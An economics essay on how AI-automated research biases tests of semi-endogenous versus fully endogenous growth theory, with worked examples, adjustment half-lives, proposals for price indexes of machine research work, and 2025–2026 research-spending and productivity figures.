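Economists have so far tested the two theories on research done mainly by people, measuring it by headcounts or budgets. In AI laboratories, computing power already makes up more than half of the research input. If other fields follow, machines will supply most of the growth in research. The usual measures miss much of that growth, so tests that rely on them can favour the wrong theory.

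### Counting only the people

In a hypothetical economy, the true β is 3.1, λ is 1, and the population and the number of human researchers are constant. Machines do half of the research tasks, and machine work grows by 12.4 percent a year, so effective research input grows by 6.2 percent a year. That supports productivity growth of 2 percent a year. This growth is semi-endogenous because it lasts only as long as research input keeps growing. If machine work stopped increasing, productivity growth would halve within about 16 years.

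An economist who counts researchers will see the same number of people produce 2 percent growth every year, and will conclude that β is 0 and growth is fully endogenous. The standard national tests will all wrongly favour fully endogenous theory. The number of researchers is flat while productivity rises, so the two cannot be cointegrated. The number of researchers per worker is constant, as fully endogenous theory requires. A semi-endogenous forecast based on headcount would put productivity 13 percent too low after 20 years, while a fully endogenous forecast would be correct. Even Herzer's method, which favoured semi-endogenous theory, would reject it here.

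Measuring research by spending only partly helps. Suppose the economy spends a constant share of its output on research and the labour share is 0.6. Output and wages then both grow by 3.3 percent a year, and the usual measures give these results.

| Measure of research | Growth per year | Apparent β |
|---|---|---|
| Effective input of people and machines | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| Spending adjusted for general inflation | 3.3% | 1.7 |
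| Spending divided by wages | 0 | 0 |
| Spending as a share of GDP | 0 | 0 |
| Number of researchers | 0 | 0 |

Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, works when wages are the main cost of research. When machine work gets cheaper every year, this method biases the test towards fully endogenous theory.

With λ = 1, the estimate of β is too low by the unmeasured growth in research input divided by productivity growth. If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, missing 3 percentage points of annual growth in research input lowers the estimate of β from 3.1 to 0.1. If agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) replaced some researchers, the headcount would fall while productivity rose, and a β estimated from headcount would be negative, as though research were getting easier.

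### Why a constant research share no longer helps

The figure of 1.7 in the table does not depend on the true β. When the population is constant and research takes a constant share of output, research spending grows as fast as output, which grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as productivity. Dividing the growth rate of spending by that of productivity therefore always gives 1/0.6, or 1.67. This is also the β at which fully automated research puts an economy on the threshold of explosive growth, so an economist using this measure could conclude that an economy was at the threshold when it was far from it.

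A stable research share was consistent with both theories when people did the research, and it still is, but the reasons now differ. In the semi-endogenous example, spending on machines grows by 3.3 percent a year and buys 12.4 percent more machine work, so the price of that work falls by about 9 percent a year. In the spending version of fully endogenous theory, research gets more expensive instead, so the same share buys a constant amount of research per product. Growth is steady in both economies too, so only the price of research distinguishes them.

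A constant share does not rule out explosive growth either, since an economy past the threshold could accelerate without any change in the share.

### Slower adjustment near the threshold

Economists could also wait and see whether a rise in growth fades, as semi-endogenous theory predicts. Automation makes the wait much longer. Without depreciation, two equations describe how the growth rates of capital, g_K, and productivity, g_A, change over time:

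rate of change of ln g_K = g_A − (1 − α)(g_K − n)

rate of change of ln g_A = f_A g_K + (1 − f_A) n − β g_A

Both are zero on the long-run path. Close to that path, the equations are approximately linear, and any gap between actual and long-run growth is the sum of two parts, each of which halves in a fixed time. The slower part determines how long the economy takes to settle. With human researchers, n = 1 percent and a labour share of 0.6, the half-life is 75 years for capital and 69 years for ideas. Automated research links the two, because new ideas raise output, higher output adds to capital, and more capital does more research. The shorter half-life then falls to 23 years, but the longer one rises to about 160.

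| Research automated (f_A) | Production automated (f_Y) | Long-run growth of A | Slower half-life | Part of that gap closed in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32% | 75 years | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.44% | 123 years | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70% | 162 years | 19% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.14% | 209 years | 15% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.10% | 256 years | 13% |

The half-lives are inversely proportional to population growth, so they would all double at half a percent a year. A low β also slows adjustment, as Ha and Howitt pointed out, but automation slows it even when β stays at 3.1.

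Economies on different sides of the threshold also look alike for a long time. Suppose machines do all research in three economies and take over 40, 46 and 50 percent of people's production tasks respectively. The first is semi-endogenous, the second is on the threshold, and the third is heading for explosive growth. In all three, productivity and population each start out growing at 1 percent. If capital keeps pace with output, productivity grows as follows.

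| Years | 40% of production tasks | 46% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.18% | 1.28% | 1.38% |
| 50 | 1.36% | 1.65% | 1.94% |
| 100 | 1.75% | 2.72% | 4.54% |

In practice capital would lag behind, narrowing the gaps further. After 25 years, neighbouring economies differ by 0.1 percentage points, less than an ordinary revision to the data. In December 2025, for example, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of a single year's growth by 0.2 points (*Revised total factor productivity 2024*). Jones and Tonetti found the same problem in their model with bottlenecks, where output per person is "remarkably similar" for 75 years whether growth eventually explodes or slows down.

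Tests that rely on the path of growth alone fail because the economy adjusts slowly. An economist who could measure effective research input would not have to wait for the economy to settle, since the idea production function relates each year's growth to that year's research input and level of productivity.

### A research series that includes machines

Official surveys were designed for research done by people. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, which presents the US government's survey of companies for 2023, reports that 2.1 million people worked on research and development, including 1.4 million researchers. It also reports $38 billion of spending on long-lived assets for research, divided into land, buildings, equipment, software and other assets. Equipment includes both chips and microscopes, and a company's capital spending excludes computing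 that it rents.

Figures for spending on AI research do not measure spending on research done by AI. NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise* puts artificial intelligence at $37 billion, or 5 percent of American business research spending, in 2022, but this covers research about AI. When a drug company uses agents to plan its experiments, the cost counts as drug research.

A better series would combine people and machines as the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines labour and capital, by weighting the growth of each input by its share of cost. Suppose a laboratory spends 70 percent of its budget on people and 30 percent on machine work. If the number of people grows by 1 percent and the machine work by 50 percent, research input grows by about 16 percent. The Bureau updates its weights every year, which matters if σ is below 1 in research, because the scarce input then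 takes a growing share of the cost.

The harder problem is choosing a unit of machine work. Chip-hours don't reflect improvements in software, token counts don't reflect that a better model does more with each token, and agent counts don't reflect differences in speed and ability. A price index could avoid these problems by tracking the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. If that cost falls from $100 to $60 while a laboratory's spending on agents rises by 20 percent, the laboratory is getting twice as much machine work. Adjusting the spending for 3 percent general inflation instead would show a rise of only 17 percent.

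Statisticians must score the tasks without reference to the discoveries that follow. If they rated agents by how much the agents raised productivity, measured research input would rise in step with progress by construction, and β would always come out near zero. They would also need to update the set of tasks regularly, because the tasks that machines do almost for free would soon be a poor guide to the cost of the remaining ones.

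General price indexes can be far off as measures of the price of research. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates that American research spending reached $993 billion in 2024, a rise of 6 percent, or 3.4 percent after inflation. This adjustment implies that research became 2.5 percent more expensive. An index that included the falling price of machine work would rise less or even fall, so measured research input would grow faster.

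### Productivity instead of papers

AI can also inflate the usual counts of ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, 2026). An economist who measured new ideas by papers and research input by mathematicians would estimate that research had suddenly become much easier. The size of the effect would depend on whether the economist counted manuscripts or problems.

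Neither count measures A. A theorem raises output per unit of labour and capital only when someone uses it to produce something, which may take decades in pure mathematics. The results may still be very valuable to mathematicians, but a large number of theorems is no more evidence of productivity growth than a large number of patents or predicted crystals.

Total factor productivity needs an adjustment too. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) treats past research spending as capital. In 2024, research contributed 0.7 percentage points to the 2.7 percent growth of capital input in private nonfarm business. Capital makes up about 40 percent of costs, so research added about 0.3 points to the growth in combined inputs, which the Bureau subtracts from output growth to obtain productivity. The published figure therefore leaves out part of what firms gain from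 their own research. In a research boom, the subtraction grows at once, while the benefits may come years later. A test should use a productivity series that does not subtract research capital, or at least check whether the result depends on it.

### Lasting shifts between sectors

In steady growth, research input and productivity rise together, so economists can estimate only the ratio λ/β from national data. To estimate λ and β separately, they need research input to change for a reason other than steady growth and then stay at its new level. If a sector's research doubles permanently relative to its old trend, they can estimate λ from the immediate jump in productivity growth and β from how quickly the extra growth fades. In fully endogenous theory, the extra growth does not fade unless the sector also develops more products. Comparing sectors removes the effects of recessions and other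 changes that affect all of them.

Tests in single sectors can also give results much sooner than tests on the whole economy. The time it takes for half of the extra growth to disappear, in years, is about 0.4 divided by the annual rate at which the sector's research productivity normally falls. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, that is four years for corn seed and six for computer chips. In AI software, with a β of 1 and the recent pace of progress, it would be less than half a year. These times assume that the sector's research input keeps to its new path. Where a sector's own advances supply its researchers, as in AI software, the extra growth fades more slowly or not at all, so the test has to compare progress with the research input used.

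OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026) reports that software's share of research spending among the largest corporate investors has risen from 20 to 35 percent since 2018, while the share of cars and aerospace has fallen from 27 to 17 percent. Software research spending has therefore nearly tripled relative to spending on cars and aerospace.

Companies chose this shift, however, and they spend more where they expect progress to be easy. Rapid progress in software after 2018 could be as much a cause of the spending as a result of it, which would make the effect of research look larger and more lasting than it is.

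Government budgets often change for political reasons, so they are better suited to a test. OECD (2026) reports that in 2024 government research budgets for energy and the environment fell by 8 percent, while those for defence rose by 11.5 percent in the European Union and by 17.9 percent in Japan. Defence research is a poor test because weapons have no market prices. The energy cut is too small. Even if all energy research had fallen by 8 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year in that field would have slowed only to 0.92 percent at λ = 1. A useful test would need a cut or increase several times larger that lasts for years.

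The test also needs a count of product lines in each sector, because extra products could otherwise explain any fading.

### Which results would favour which theory

The table assumes that research input includes machine work at a proper price.

| Result | Theory it favours |
|---|---|
| Research per product grows for decades, and productivity growth stays the same | Semi-endogenous |
| Total research grows, but research per product and productivity growth stay the same | Fully endogenous |
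| Research per product in one sector rises for good, and its productivity growth jumps and then falls back | Semi-endogenous |
| Research per product in one sector rises for good, and its productivity growth stays higher for much longer than the expected half-life | Fully endogenous |
| Machine work stops getting cheaper, and growth fades although the research share is unchanged | Semi-endogenous |
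| Machine work stops getting cheaper, and growth continues at the same rate | Fully endogenous |
| The research share of output and productivity growth are both stable | Neither |
| National growth accelerates | Neither |

Accelerating growth favours neither theory because automated research can cause it in both. To tell them apart, economists would have to check whether a given rate of growth takes more research per product than it did when productivity was lower. If it does, β is above zero, as semi-endogenous theory predicts.

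A mixture of the two theories, like Cozzi's, would make the sector results harder to interpret. Growth might fall only part of the way back to its old rate, and in a short time series that would look the same as a slow but full return.

### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

Research spending and the number of researchers are already diverging in some countries. South Korea's research spending rose by 6.3 percent in 2025, but its number of researchers rose by only 1.1 percent (The Korea Times, *Korea's R&D spending up 6% year-on-year in 2025*, 2026). For the same productivity growth, β is almost six times as large when estimated from spending as when estimated from headcount. Inflation, higher pay, equipment and computing could all explain the gap between spending and headcount growth, but the published totals do not show how much each contributed.

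China is also spending a rising share of its output on research. Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that the share reached 2.8 percent of GDP, up 0.11 percentage points in a year and above the OECD average of 2.72 percent for the first time. A rising share is more useful than a stable one for testing the theories, but only over decades.

Research spending is growing fastest in the digital industries. IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reports OECD figures for 60 of the largest corporate investors, whose research spending grew by 13.9 percent after inflation in the year to the first half of 2026, up from 5.6 percent in 2025. Software companies raised theirs by 23 percent and makers of computer hardware and electronics by 20 percent, but life sciences companies by only 2 percent. Spending in cars and aerospace fell. Government research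 budgets across the OECD fell by 2.7 percent in 2025. The company figures cover only the largest investors, so they probably overstate growth in research as a whole.

National statistics barely reflect the growth in computing power. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the contribution of information processing equipment to capital growth fell for two years in a row, to 0.3 percentage points in 2024, although the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips was doubling about every ten months. The equipment category also includes photocopiers and medical instruments. For 2025, the Bureau has published capital figures for only six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, so they don't show computers separately.

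American productivity has grown faster since 2019, but the figures show no clear break in the trend. Total factor productivity in private nonfarm business grew by 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. The yearly rates in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) were 3.9 percent in 2021, −1.1 in 2022, 1.6 in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025. Swings that large, caused partly by the pandemic, easily hide a change of 0.4 points.

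More recent figures measure output per hour of work. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is a less direct measure of ideas, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment. Total factor productivity accounted for only 0.8 percentage points of the 2.2 percent rise in 2025. Detailed figures for individual industries arrive later still. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics published 2023 productivity figures for 86 manufacturing industries in June 2026.

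The Tribune also reports that labour's share of output fell to 53 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the multiplicative model with β = 3.1 and fully automated research, growth becomes explosive once labour's share is below 1/3.1, or 32 percent, so the reported share is still far above the threshold. Labour's share measures how far machines have taken over production but does not help to estimate β. If σ is below 1, the share could stay high or even rise while automation continues.

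The research boom is too recent to have had a visible effect on productivity under either theory. If all research input grew by 13.9 percent in a year and λ were 1, productivity growth of 1 percent would rise to only about 1.14 percent, a change smaller than the revision for 2024. But if the boom lasted, it would let us tell the theories apart much sooner than the slow adjustments calculated above. If research kept growing at that pace and the number of products stayed fixed, productivity growth would reach about 1.6 percent after five years and 2.2 percent after ten with β = 3.1, compared with 1.9 percent and 3.7 percent with β = 0.

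A ten-year boom on that scale would be expensive if the price of research did not fall. In an economy growing by 2.7 percent a year, research spending would rise from the OECD average of 2.7 percent of GDP to almost 8 percent, well above South Korea's 5.2 percent. With cheaper machine work, the same growth in research input would cost much less, but economists could not measure that growth without a price index for the work.
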